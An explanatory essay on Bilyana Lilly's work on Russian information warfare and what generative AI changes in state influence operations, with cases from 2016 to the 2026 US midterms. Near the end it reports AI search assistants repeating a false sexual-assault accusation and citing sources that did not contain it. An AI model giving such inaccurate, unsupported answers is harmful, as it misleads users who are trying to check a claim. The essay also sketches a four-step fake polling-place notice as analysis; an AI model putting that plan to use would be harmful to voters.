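# Bilyana Lilly on generative AI, disinformation and state influence operations

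## Bilyana Lilly's work on Russian information warfare

Bilyana Lilly is a cybersecurity and policy researcher who studies how the Russian government combines hacking, propaganda and political pressure to weaken other states. Her main work is the academic book *Russian Information Warfare* (2022). In her novel *Digital Mindhunters* (2024), several governments chase an AI technology that can sway foreign opinion. ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public in November 2022. Lilly has since argued, mostly in conversation, that AI strengthens methods Russia was already using. Judging that claim requires knowing what those methods were and how well Lilly documented them.

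Lilly earned a PhD in policy analysis at the graduate school of RAND, an American policy research organisation. According to Warsaw Security Forum's *Bilyana Lilly*, a profile from her years there, she led teams and co-wrote reports on Russian hackers, information warfare, election security and machine learning for text analysis. Her first book was about Russian policy on missile defence. She chairs the Democratic Resilience Track of the Forum, a security conference in Poland. She is also an adjunct fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, and an associate director at the consulting firm Accenture, according to FDD's *Dr. Bilyana Lilly*.

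### The basic terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. For example, forged documents purporting to show that Emmanuel Macron had an offshore bank account appeared two hours before the last televised debate of the 2017 French presidential election. In *Bringing order through CHAOS*, Lilly (2020) distinguishes disinformation from propaganda, which is biased but not necessarily fabricated. The hostile coverage of Macron by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was propaganda whether or not a given story was true.

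An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shift what a target audience believes or does. In 2016 Russian trolls, people paid to post under false identities, posed as Americans and argued both sides of the gun control debate. Operators also use bots, or automated accounts. In a hack-and-leak operation, operators steal private material and release it to damage a target, as Russian military intelligence did in 2016 with emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party.

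A proxy is a person, company or website that carries a state's message while hiding the state's role. Lilly's example, in an interview for The CyberWire's *Digital Mindhunters* (2024), is Voice of Europe, a website in Prague that channelled Russian money to far-right politicians and spread anti-Ukrainian views. Using proxies is one part of information warfare, which is a state's combined use of propaganda, disinformation and cyber operations against an adversary. Lilly also includes the political, economic and military moves that accompany such a campaign, because they are part of information warfare in Russian doctrine. In 2008, Russia waged information warfare against Georgia while its army fought there.

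Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, such as ChatGPT. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that passes for a recording of something real. Russia used deepfakes of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, during its invasion of Ukraine, according to *A Crash Course in Russian Information Warfare* (2024), a write-up of a talk by Lilly from the security company ExtraHop. The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a minister caught on a genuine recording might escape blame by calling it AI-generated if enough voters doubt that it is real. Narrative tracking means finding out where a story starts online, which accounts amplify it and how it spreads. An analyst might trace a rumour about a closed polling station to the first few accounts that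 posted it.

### From Estonia to the 2016 US election

In the podcast interview *Digital Mindhunters* (8th Layer Insights, 2024), Lilly calls the Russians the "classic teachers" of foreign influence operations and begins with Estonia in 2007. That spring the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and attackers took down Estonian websites by flooding them with traffic in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In her 2020 article Lilly treats Russian economic sanctions on Estonia as part of the same operation. In the interview she describes the early Russian model as a blend of disinformation, hack-and-leak operations and propaganda. That description fits 2016 better than 2007, when the cyberattacks mainly disrupted websites rather than stealing information.

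The Estonian attacks were also highly visible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Russia's Cyber Strategy* (2021), an analysis that cites Lilly and the researcher Joe Cheravitch, contrasts Russia with China and the United States, which have mostly used their cyber capabilities for espionage or sabotage that can go undetected for months or years. Russian operations from Estonia onward often drew immediate attention by design, because publicity helps an operation whose purpose is psychological. The social media part of the playbook relied on concealment instead, since a troll is useful only while readers believe the account belongs to a fellow citizen.

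In Lilly's account of the 2016 US election, as given by ExtraHop, Russia began with old-fashioned spying, because its operatives had to learn how the electoral college works and which states were close enough for targeted pressure to matter. Troll farms then pushed extreme positions on both sides of gun control, abortion and police violence to make agreement impossible. Meanwhile, hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee. They held back what they stole and released it to coincide with a media campaign during the party's national convention, and the party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned. US prosecutors indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in 2018. Russia also sponsored protests during and after the campaign.

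Lilly measured the overt side herself, counting the articles about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump that Sputnik published for American readers each day. Coverage rose markedly in the month before the vote and was critical of Clinton and favourable to Trump. A large share of the October and early November articles referred to the stolen DNC documents. The theft had given the state outlet real material, which it kept in circulation. Lilly's counts do not measure how many Americans read the articles or changed their vote because of them.

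Coverage then rose again after election day. Lilly reads this as a sign that Moscow's long-term aim is to wear down trust in democratic government, and that getting a particular candidate elected is only one possible goal. The American numbers alone only weakly support this, since any news outlet would write more about a surprise president-elect. Her French evidence is stronger. After Macron won in 2017, Sputnik's French service ran stories about low turnout, damaged and stolen ballots, and protests against the result, as one would expect from an outlet trying to discredit an election after its preferred candidate had lost.

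ExtraHop reports that Lilly disagrees with those who called the 2016 campaign unprecedented. Her 2020 article specifies that the campaign's magnitude was new, but that Russia had already pursued similar objectives with similar tools and tactics across the Western world. The distinction also applies to AI, where it is easier to argue for a change in scale than a change in kind.

### The CHAOS framework and the 2022 book

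The counts come from a framework Lilly calls CHAOS, for "Cyber, Hype, and Associated OperationS". She plots each campaign on a single timeline. The cyber part lists the known stages of the most effective hacking operation. "Hype" is the daily number of articles about the main candidates or parties in Russian state media that the target population can read. The associated operations are whatever else the Russian government supported in the same weeks: official visits and speeches, cancelled trade, protests, and troop movements. Lilly adds the target country's countermeasures and outside events, such as summits, that might have influenced Russian decisions. An analyst can then see whether a leak, a burst of articles, and a protest coincided.

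Lilly deliberately left trolls and bots out of the measured part of CHAOS. Social media companies released detailed data on Russian accounts after the 2016 US election, but comparable data for that year's Bulgarian and Montenegrin elections are hard to compile, and an incomplete sample could mislead. State media are public and can be counted. CHAOS therefore measures the overt side of a campaign, whereas much of the worry about generative AI concerns covert accounts and fabricated recordings. An analyst could apply the framework correctly to a campaign in 2026 and still learn little about how much of it was written by AI.

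Lilly drew tentative conclusions from comparing the United States in 2016 with France in 2017. Russian hackers did not compromise critical election infrastructure in either country. Their main operations were hack-and-leak attacks on political campaigns. The stolen material had far less effect in France, where it spread little on social media and made up only a small part of Sputnik's coverage. Lilly attributes this partly to French media ethics and to government policies against reporting it. Russia's role in the French leaks was also less clear than in the American ones, and the people who amplified them included American white supremacists whose agenda happened to match Moscow's. A message that serves Russia may therefore spread without Russian help, which makes influence operations harder to study, with or without AI.

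Lilly planned to extend the comparison to a dozen more cases in her dissertation and book, but settled on seven for *Russian Information Warfare* (2022), which she finished before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The book opens with chapters on Russian military thinking and ways of analysing cyber operations. It then covers Estonia, Bulgaria, the US elections of 2016 and 2020, Norway, Montenegro, France and Germany. The Bulgarian case includes assassinations and explosions as well as DDoS attacks on political institutions, and the German case includes the hacking of parliament. Lilly travelled to countries closer to Russia for her research. She told The CyberWire that government and intelligence officers there described cases that nobody had published.

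The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, summarized Lilly's argument when it announced *Russian Information Warfare* (2022), a public conversation between Lilly and Carnegie fellow Gavin Wilde. It said that election disinformation, coup plots and protests all serve Moscow's goal of creating chaos without crossing the threshold of armed conflict. These operations do not always succeed. In her chapter titles, Lilly describes Sputnik as crashing and burning in Norway and credits Montenegro, a tiny country, with withstanding a great power. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* praises the data-driven treatment of each case and Lilly's willingness to name Russia as the attacker where journalists and intelligence agencies tend to hedge.

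The book is a sound guide to what Russia could do with people, money and stolen files. Its evidence predates the wide use of generative AI, so it can serve as a baseline for claims about AI but cannot confirm them.

### Did Iran and China learn from Russia?

Lilly told 8th Layer Insights that Russia set the example in 2007 and 2016, and that China and Iran followed it into American politics with their own aims. She said China cares most about Taiwan, while Russia wants to reduce foreign aid to Ukraine. Iran also uses disinformation but has been more aggressive with cyber operations. In 2024 it tried a hack-and-leak operation that looked to Lilly very much like Russia's in 2016. This time, the newspapers that received the material recognised an Iranian state source and declined to publish it.

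The sequence is suggestive, and Iran's 2024 attempt does look like imitation. But Lilly cites no document, defector or shared personnel to show that anyone in Tehran or Beijing studied the Russian cases. The method is cheap and made headlines around the world for years, so other states would hardly need Russia to teach it to them. Lilly also told The CyberWire that she is "still a student" on China.

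### What Lilly has said about AI

The record is thin, thinner than the titles of her appearances suggest, and much of it is conversation, not research. In date order:

- On 11 June 2024 ExtraHop published its account of her talk. It includes the point that AI has made deepfakes very cheap. The author, a marketing writer, paraphrases throughout, so the wording is not hers. The account also mentions a talk at that year's RSA Conference, a security industry event, where Lilly argued that the war in Ukraine made it harder for Russia to interfere in US politics.
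- OODA Loop's *Dr. Bilyana Lilly on Russian Information Warfare and Navigating Future Risks*, a podcast of 4 September 2024, was billed as a discussion of influence campaigns, Ukraine and the coming US election. AI is not among the topics listed.
- The 8th Layer Insights interview of 17 September 2024 is her fullest statement. Lilly discusses deepfakes, the faster creation and spread of disinformation, proxies, and what the public and government might do. Two ideas that come up in it, the liar's dividend and narrative tracking, come from the host, Perry Carpenter.
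- *Digital Mindhunters* followed on 30 October 2024. Lilly says she modelled its villains on real cases, but it is a thriller, and its AI technology is a plot device.
- The CyberWire interview of 8 December 2024 has artificial intelligence in its title. The interviewer, Brandon Karpf, brings the subject up, and Lilly does not take it up. She talks instead about paid influencers, about disinformation that now reaches people "down to the household level", and about the Chinese operations she expects.
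- On 13 April 2025 she gave a keynote on the motives behind Russian state hacking, SANS's *Russia and the Cyber Battlefield* (2025), for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS.
- Cyber Leaders' *Cyber Warfare, Disinformation, and Geopolitical Risks with Dr. Bilyana Lilly* (2025), a podcast episode of 27 June 2025, is the latest item here. SANS, which produces the series, describes a conversation about Russian cyber attacks and disinformation and about Chinese industrial policy. AI does not appear in the description.

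Nearly everything specific therefore comes from one podcast and one company's paraphrase, both from 2024. Lilly gave the podcast interview to promote a novel and answered questions as they came. The published transcript has evident slips ("all free actors" where she must have said "three"), so its exact wording is weak evidence. Her figure for how many governments use AI to sway opinion comes from a report by Freedom House, a human rights organisation, not her own research. Readers can check the article counts in her writing about Sputnik in 2016 against the dates, but her remarks about AI are an experienced analyst's expectations about the tools of 2024.

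## What Lilly says generative AI changes

In the 8th Layer Insights interview of 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the US presidential election, Perry Carpenter asked Lilly what AI adds to campaigns that already have bots, trolls and social media algorithms. She said it amplifies the existing threat, and she discussed speed first.

### Faster to make and harder to spot

Lilly called AI another tool for "the rapid creation and spread of disinformation". A language model can write a hundred versions of a rumour in minutes, but getting people to see them still takes accounts, followers, advertising money or luck with a platform's recommendations. Lilly did not explain how AI helps with the spread. One likely way is through automated accounts that argue like people, which Carpenter described in his introduction, along with fake personas that have years of invented history.

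Lilly did not quantify how much generative AI helps influence operations. In her two long 2024 interviews, she did not say what a fake cost before and after ChatGPT, or offer any measure of whether AI-written messages persuade better than a paid troll's. The omission matters because Russia already had trolls. Faster writing would help its operators a great deal if they were short of text, but much less if they were short of readers.

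Lilly also said in the same interview that fakes can look so authentic that defenders struggle to catch them. Software can identify some deepfakes, she said, but "the human eye is not conditioned to do that". Carpenter recalled a 2023 study in which viewers knew that a set of videos included a deepfake. They picked the right video about 20% of the time and wrongly picked a genuine one about as often. How poor that result is depends on the number of videos in the set, since a viewer guessing at random among five would also be right 20% of the time.

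Carpenter also supplied the only demonstration. He had built telephone bots from a language model and a synthetic voice, and he tried them at the hacker convention DEF CON. In the first live test, a bot posing as a company help desk kept someone talking for ten minutes and got all the information Carpenter wanted. When the person grew suspicious, the bot overcame their doubts, helped by a faked caller number that matched the corporate office. Carpenter thought good audio and still images were more dangerous than video, because viewers notice wrong mouth movements and people on the phone are often doing something else. The test supports Lilly's point about detection, but it provides little evidence about political opinion, since tricking one person into giving up information is a different task from changing how a population thinks.

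### Disguise and personal data

Asked what to expect before the 2024 vote, Lilly predicted that foreign states would use AI and proxies to hide their involvement and make their messages more believable to Americans. She reasoned that Americans had become better at recognising Russian state media, so Russia had started passing the same narratives through others, in what she called a "cat and mouse game".

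Lilly's example, a Tennessee company that laundered Russian narratives, shows the value of a proxy but involves no AI. She did not say which part of the disguise AI would supply. Language is the obvious candidate, because a model can write idiomatic American English with local detail and avoid the clumsy phrasing that might give a foreign author away. A model cannot so easily supply an audience like the one that already trusts a paid American commentator.

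When Carpenter asked whether biased training data might matter for influence operations, Lilly agreed that a model is only as good as its data, then turned to personal data. She said that so much information about each individual is already public and that "adversaries can exploit it". She did not say how, but an operator might use it to choose targets, tailor messages to them, or harass them. Elsewhere in the interview she described colleagues who had been bullied online after publishing work on states' cyber capabilities, though she did not connect that to AI either.

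Lilly's better-known remark that disinformation now reaches people "down to the household level" comes from her December 2024 interview with The CyberWire. She was explaining why ordinary Americans should care about information warfare. Many voters follow what happens in their own community, she said, and take no interest in Russian or Chinese cyberattacks on the Pentagon, yet false narratives reach them anyway. She did not credit AI with the change or claim that it writes a different lie for every home.

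### A false notice about one polling place

In the September interview, Lilly's most concrete worry was a fake video, audio clip, picture or text about a polling station, released at the right time and aimed at the right precinct (the small district whose residents vote at one place). She mentioned fake bomb threats at European polling sites, then said the story need not be shocking. It could tell people that their polling station had moved to the other side of town.

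She sketched this operation in a few sentences, which can be expanded into four steps. First, the operator picks a precinct that leans heavily towards the candidate it wants to hurt. It then makes a notice that looks as if it came from the local election office, perhaps with a photograph of a locked school door. On election day, it posts the notice where residents will see it, such as in a neighbourhood group. Some voters then go to the wrong address, find nothing there, and run out of time or patience.

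The notice only had to mislead these voters about an address for a few hours, and they still prefer the same candidate. Suppose 2,000 people in the precinct intend to vote, 70% of them for candidate A, and the notice stops 100 of them at random. A loses about 70 votes and the opponent about 30, so A's lead shrinks by about 40 votes, which could decide a close local race.

By the same arithmetic, a larger election would be hard to swing. George W. Bush carried Florida by 537 votes in 2000, one of the narrowest results in any modern presidential contest. To erase that margin, an operator would have to stop about 1,340 voters in precincts with the same lean, repeating the success in fourteen places on one day. The operator would also have to know beforehand which state would be that close. Timing is also a problem, because officials have all day to correct a notice sent in the morning, and most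 people have voted by the last hour.

Jackson and Hendrix (2026) say in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. They introduce work by Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and colleagues at Clemson University, who followed fabricated stories about Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. Such a campaign succeeds by attracting attention. The polling-place fake doesn't depend on persuasion either, but it has to change what people do on one particular day, and publicity would hurt it because officials and journalists would notice and correct it.

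Defenders cannot prepare for every false story. Lilly said there are "so many different narratives we can't even anticipate". For example, in a modest county with 200 polling places, an operator with ten plausible stories (moved, flooded, closed early, out of ballots and so on) and four formats has 8,000 combinations to choose from. But nearly all of these lies contradict the same short list of correct addresses and opening hours, which election officials can publish without having foreseen the lie. Lilly's proposal for a central fact-checking site relies on similar logic. It is harder to reach the same residents before the polls close.

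AI is useful to this plan but not essential. Carpenter recalled posts from 2016 telling people that they could vote by text message, which anyone could have written without AI. AI adds the photograph of the locked door, a recording in the voice of a local official, and enough variants to try the plan in many precincts at once. Lilly was not certain that such fakes work. She noted that turnout stayed high in New Hampshire's 2024 primary despite a robocall in a faked Joe Biden voice, and hoped that news coverage of deepfakes had made people more resilient.

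### The older methods that remain

In December 2024 Brandon Karpf of The CyberWire asked Lilly what she expected over the next two years. She predicted more Chinese influence operations and more Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure, the latter partly in response to the tariffs Donald Trump had promised. She also expected Russia and China to keep spreading disinformation and sponsoring influencers and politicians, because it "has proven to be a successful tactic in other places". Her forecast did not include generative AI, even though she was promoting a novel about an AI influence weapon, which suggests that she regards money and people as the core of the method.

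In Lilly's account, foreign operators look for people who are already angry or marginalised and amplify what those people believe. Russian, Chinese or Iranian narratives then act as the trigger. She also blamed where people get their news, comparing news from X and Reddit to junk food. On this view, an operator gains more from knowing a society's existing quarrels than from producing flawless video, although AI would make it cheaper to write for each side.

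Lilly worries about paid influencers because their followers already trust them. When someone whose opinions people have followed for years starts repeating a foreign government's line, she thinks it is very difficult to explain to the public what has happened. She traced the practice back to her native Bulgaria, where her research in Bulgarian-language sources confirmed rumours she had long heard that Russia had influenced journalists and senior politicians, through funding or through ties formed while they studied in Russia. The Voice of Europe website and the American influencer cases of 2024 looked to her like the same methods used further west.

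Lilly also insisted that small organisations with small budgets face threats from several states that have spent years preparing, while American media and government tend to concentrate on one adversary at a time. A hospital might face North Korean ransomware one day and Russian ransomware the next, followed by a Chinese espionage campaign. She also gave an example of Chinese disinformation, claims that an American weather weapon had caused the fires in Hawaii, but did not mention AI in connection with it.

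### When false stories lead to violence

Near the end of the September interview, Carpenter asked Lilly whether he should have asked her anything else. She raised the link between online falsehoods and physical harm. Her example was 5G mobile networks. People who believed that 5G caused cancer, autism or Covid-19 set fire to mobile masts in Britain and Canada.

Lilly put the British total at "I think, over 75 towers" and gave no source. She was recalling the figure in conversation, so it is enough to show that the arsons were more than a few isolated incidents, but it is not a reliable count. The attacks she meant took place early in the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and did not depend on generative AI. She did not attribute the rumours to any government. She called them disinformation, which implies intent to deceive, but many people who spread them presumably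 believed them, as the arsonists apparently did.

The case therefore shows that a crude falsehood can be enough to set off violence when frightened people want to act on it. AI might make such violence more frequent by putting more falsehoods into circulation, which would give more of them a chance to catch on, but Lilly offered no evidence of that.

### What is real in *Digital Mindhunters*

Lilly turned to fiction because her academic work had confined her to evidence and trends, and she had stories she couldn't use there. She told The CyberWire that she also hoped fiction would reach people who would never listen to a cybersecurity podcast, since they are targets as much as soldiers and officials are.

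The heroine, Riley, is an American analyst born in Eastern Europe. At a military conference outside Moscow, she follows senior officers to a building, talks her way in, and hears them discuss using AI and other technologies to change opinion abroad. On the plane home, she discovers that she is carrying the AI technology everyone in the book is after. Several countries are developing their own. BookBaby's sales page for *Digital Mindhunters* lists the book as an espionage thriller and also describes an assassination plot and a Chinese spy network that steals data and manipulates American voters.

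Lilly turns several of her arguments into scenes. Russian and Chinese villains attack at once, although her editor wanted a single threat. Lilly wanted to show that experts fall for phishing too, so a hacker gets crucial information by tricking someone with a very simple fake message. In the episode closest to the 5G case, an activist reads disinformation and organises a protest, sincerely believing it will help the country, and the protest turns violent. Lilly avoids calling such people "useful idiots" because, she says, everyone has clicked on something they should not have.

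The book's opening combines two of her own experiences. She attended a Russian military exhibition with a pass and photographed a public display showing the country's top commanders. A soldier seized her phone. She grabbed it back and ran, he chased her, and an American general later smoothed things over. On another occasion, she got into a Russian military conference she was not supposed to attend. She would not give details, but said that Riley's entry into the conference is "99% true". RH-ISAC's *Fireside Chat with Dr. Bilyana Lilly*, a notice for an April 2026 talk, also says her unusual experiences shaped the book's characters.

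Her friends inspired most of the characters, and the spies and assassins are based on cases she had read about. She joked that she had "literally just plagiarized" the Chinese thefts from the published literature. She has not said that she overheard Russian officers planning an AI campaign, or that a single device like the one in the book exists.

For the technology, Lilly instead pointed to a trend, citing the Freedom House report, which by her account found about 16 countries using AI to influence opinion, sow doubt or attack opponents. The figure as she gave it does not separate governments manipulating their own citizens from governments targeting foreigners, a distinction she drew later in the interview. It shows that governments had begun to use AI for propaganda, but not that any of them could reliably change foreign minds with it. A thriller cannot show that either, however many of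 its scenes really happened. In a written summary of the December episode, Karpf, the interviewer, says that the Russian campaign in the novel mirrors today's mix of AI, human spying and disinformation, but Lilly did not put it that way in the conversation.

In the novel, the attempt to interfere in the American election fails. Lilly told Carpenter that she gave Riley one sentence in the last chapter hinting that some of the effects may last.

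## How much of this has been observed in real operations

In her September 2024 interview, Lilly gave three examples of AI in political deception: Freedom House's count of 16 countries where it had been used, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, and the New Hampshire robocall in Joe Biden's voice. None is a clear case of one state using AI on another state's public. Since 2024, AI companies, governments and researchers have found clearer cases in a series of operations they traced to Russia.

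### Lilly's three examples

Freedom House's figure comes from the 2023 edition of its annual survey, *Freedom on the Net*, which found at least 16 countries where people had used generative AI to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. Lilly says the countries themselves "are using AI", which implies that their governments were responsible. Some were. Venezuelan state media, for example, ran videos in which AI-generated presenters from an invented English-language channel praised the government. But the survey also covered uses by political parties and their supporters. The figure is a minimum for how widely the tools had spread by 2023.

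The Pentagon fake was a still picture of black smoke beside a large building, though Lilly remembered it as a video. It appeared on Twitter on 22 May 2023. Accounts with paid verification badges spread it, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, as did the Russian state broadcaster RT. Share prices dipped briefly before the local fire department denied the story that same morning. Nobody has publicly established who made the picture. RT's post shows that a Russian state outlet will pass on a convenient fake, but it is not evidence that Russia commissioned this one.

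Steve Kramer, an American political operative, admitted commissioning the robocall, which urged Biden's supporters to "save your vote" for the general election. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Those figures support what Lilly said about speed.

Her reassurance about the call is weaker. She inferred from the high turnout that it had done little, which may be right, but high turnout rules out only a mass collapse. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 voters received the call. If it kept one in fifty of them at home, Biden's write-in campaign lost up to 400 votes. More than 400,000 people voted in the state's two primaries, so the loss would have changed the total by at most a tenth of one percent, too little to notice. Most of those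 people were also voting in the Republican contest between Donald Trump and Nikki Haley, while the call was meant for Democrats. A proper test would match the list of numbers called against the record of who voted, then compare those people with similar Democrats who were not called.

Lilly's worry about polling places partly came true that November, though without AI. On election day, polling places in several states received hoax bomb threats, and the FBI said many appeared to come from Russian email domains.

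### What Russia paid for

The Tennessee company in Lilly's account was Tenet Media. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly directing the company and funding it with nearly $10 million. The alleged scheme did not involve AI. The company bought videos from right-leaning commentators who already had large followings, and several of them said they had not known where the money came from.

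Voice of Europe did not depend on generative AI either. The Czech government imposed sanctions on the Prague website in March 2024 and accused Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician close to Vladimir Putin, of running it as a Russian influence operation. A chatbot could have written the site's articles, but the operation also relied on politicians who took money and on the contacts needed to reach them, which a chatbot could not have supplied.

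Both cases continue an older practice of reaching audiences that others have built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by the former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt, describes how Russia used a false persona to place articles on real alternative news sites in 2016 and recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020.

### Russian operations from 2024 to 2026

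AI has clearly increased how much influence operations publish. The evidence on how many real people see this material is patchy, and outside experiments, hardly anyone has measured how it affects what those people believe or do.

OpenAI provided an early baseline in May 2024, when it reported that it had cut off five covert operations, two of them Russian. The operations had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix code. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a six-step scale of how far an operation's messages spread beyond its own accounts, and it found that its tools had not meaningfully increased their audiences.

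The operators of Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, fake news reports and videos under the names of real media organisations, then email journalists and fact-checkers about them. They aim to use up the checkers' time, and a published debunking can also spread the fake to readers who would not otherwise have seen it. They have sent over 700 such emails since September 2024, and their forgeries have borrowed the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, according to *Operation Overload*, the Finnish company CheckFirst's summary of its 2025 investigation with the London non-profit Reset Tech. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the operators made 587 items in eight months, most of them with the help of free online AI tools. Several items often pushed the same story in different formats.

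The audience did not keep pace. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that followed the campaign in the second quarter of 2025, called its influence "underwhelming" in the title of its report, *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*.

The broadest count comes from EEAS (2026), the annual threat report of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. It covers 540 incidents of foreign manipulation detected in 2025, of which 147, or 27%, involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. The 2024 total was 505, according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'*, so incidents grew by 7% while those involving AI more than tripled. This suggests operators were adding AI to work they would have done anyway, which is close to what Lilly meant by amplification.

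The EEAS warns that the sample behind these counts is not representative, and the number of channels its analysts logged fell from 38,000 in 2024 to 10,500 in 2025. They attributed 29% of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% had signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks but no firm attribution, so the 147 cases are not a count of Russian AI campaigns. X accounted for 88% of the material, partly because researchers can get data from it more easily than from other platforms.

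In the foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, calls the growth in AI use exponential. The report itself found that most AI material remained poor, although some impersonations had become convincing, particularly around Moldova's elections. Operators chose quantity over quality, ordinary viewers could easily recognise many of the videos as AI-made, and few real users engaged with them. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, reviewed seven operations in *Cheap Tricks* and likewise found more speed and scale but little sophistication.

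AI can also help with the less visible parts of the work. In 2025 OpenAI found a Russian operation called Stop News, which ran TikTok videos about Africa with an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes the most elaborate cases, in which the operators had ChatGPT write a Russian script, cut it into two-sentence snippets, and turn those into prompts for a different company's video model. When operators split the work this way, each AI company sees only part of the operation. OpenAI could see the planning but could not confirm which service had made the newsreader.

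### Front organisations in 2026

By 2026 Russian operators were combining AI with the kind of proxies Lilly had described. In August OpenAI exposed a group in Russia that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, mostly in English. The International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli expert community, was at the centre of the operation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it.

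A second case, which OpenAI disclosed on 8 October, is more revealing because the staff were real. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI calls the operation Dark Clark. It ran a body called the Social Research Center in Latin America, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora there. An invented person, "Mia Clark", was behind the centre. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees apparently did their research in good faith and seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

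Surprisingly, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, though they did use it to create fake leaked documents. Forging a leak does not require the hacking that Russia needed in 2016, but the target can deny the leak outright, which the Democratic Party could not do with its own emails.

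OpenAI rated Dark Clark at 5 on its six-step scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of the rating's background deserves suspicion, because operators who report to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. Antoniuk also reports that officials denied some of the claims. These denials are better evidence of reach, because the operators' side did not control them. It is unknown whether the denials stopped the stories or whether anyone in Latin America thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

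At the same time, OpenAI banned an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place or recycle nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Editors who ran the articles gave the operation an audience it could not reach through its own social media accounts, where its AI-written comments appeared to attract little attention.

### The Talarico video

Russian activity around the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came closer to Lilly's prediction of deepfakes near polling day. From early September, the Matryoshka network posted AI-made videos on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the clips gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining them, with almost no likes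 or reposts, because fake engagement had inflated the numbers. The view counts therefore don't show how many voters saw the clips.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, another video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, judged the video likely AI-generated. He called a companion video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake". It used real photographs of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, and attributed invented claims to her.

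Darren Linvill of Clemson University linked both videos to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), his evidence was that the accounts sharing the new videos had also shared the network's earlier work. That is a good reason to suspect the same distributors, but it does not show who ordered the videos. Researchers at Graphika and the security company Alethea also pointed to Storm-1516. Two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees said a classified US report described Russian use of AI against candidates. The intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack campaigns or the voting system, so the hack-and-leak half of the 2016 method was missing.

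The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the Talarico video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Meduza reports more than 1.3 million views for one post. Given the Matryoshka clips, neither number can be taken as a count of people.

A newer development came the next morning, when Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention it. The likely cause is what researchers call a data void. For some hours, the systems could find little on the subject except the false story. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this by accident. Whether or not it was planned, someone who had never seen the video could get the accusation from a familiar product while trying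 to check it. Lilly spoke of AI speeding up both the creation and the spread of disinformation, and this is the best observed example of AI speeding up the spread.

Talarico won, as CBS News projected in *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). His win does not prove that the video was harmless, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without it. New Hampshire's turnout likewise does not prove that the robocall was harmless.

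### A Chinese comparison

The system attributed to the Chinese company GoLaxy is closer to the technology in Lilly's novel than any of the Russian cases. In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described internal company documents about a system that collects personal data, profiles individuals and writes messages tailored to them. The documents included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and described work in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or such a profiling tool.

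The documents are strong evidence of ambition and are consistent with Lilly's remark that adversaries can exploit public information about individuals. But the researchers had not found GoLaxy running a campaign inside the United States. A company's papers about its own product are also a poor guide to how well it works, and experiments are a better one.

### What experiments add

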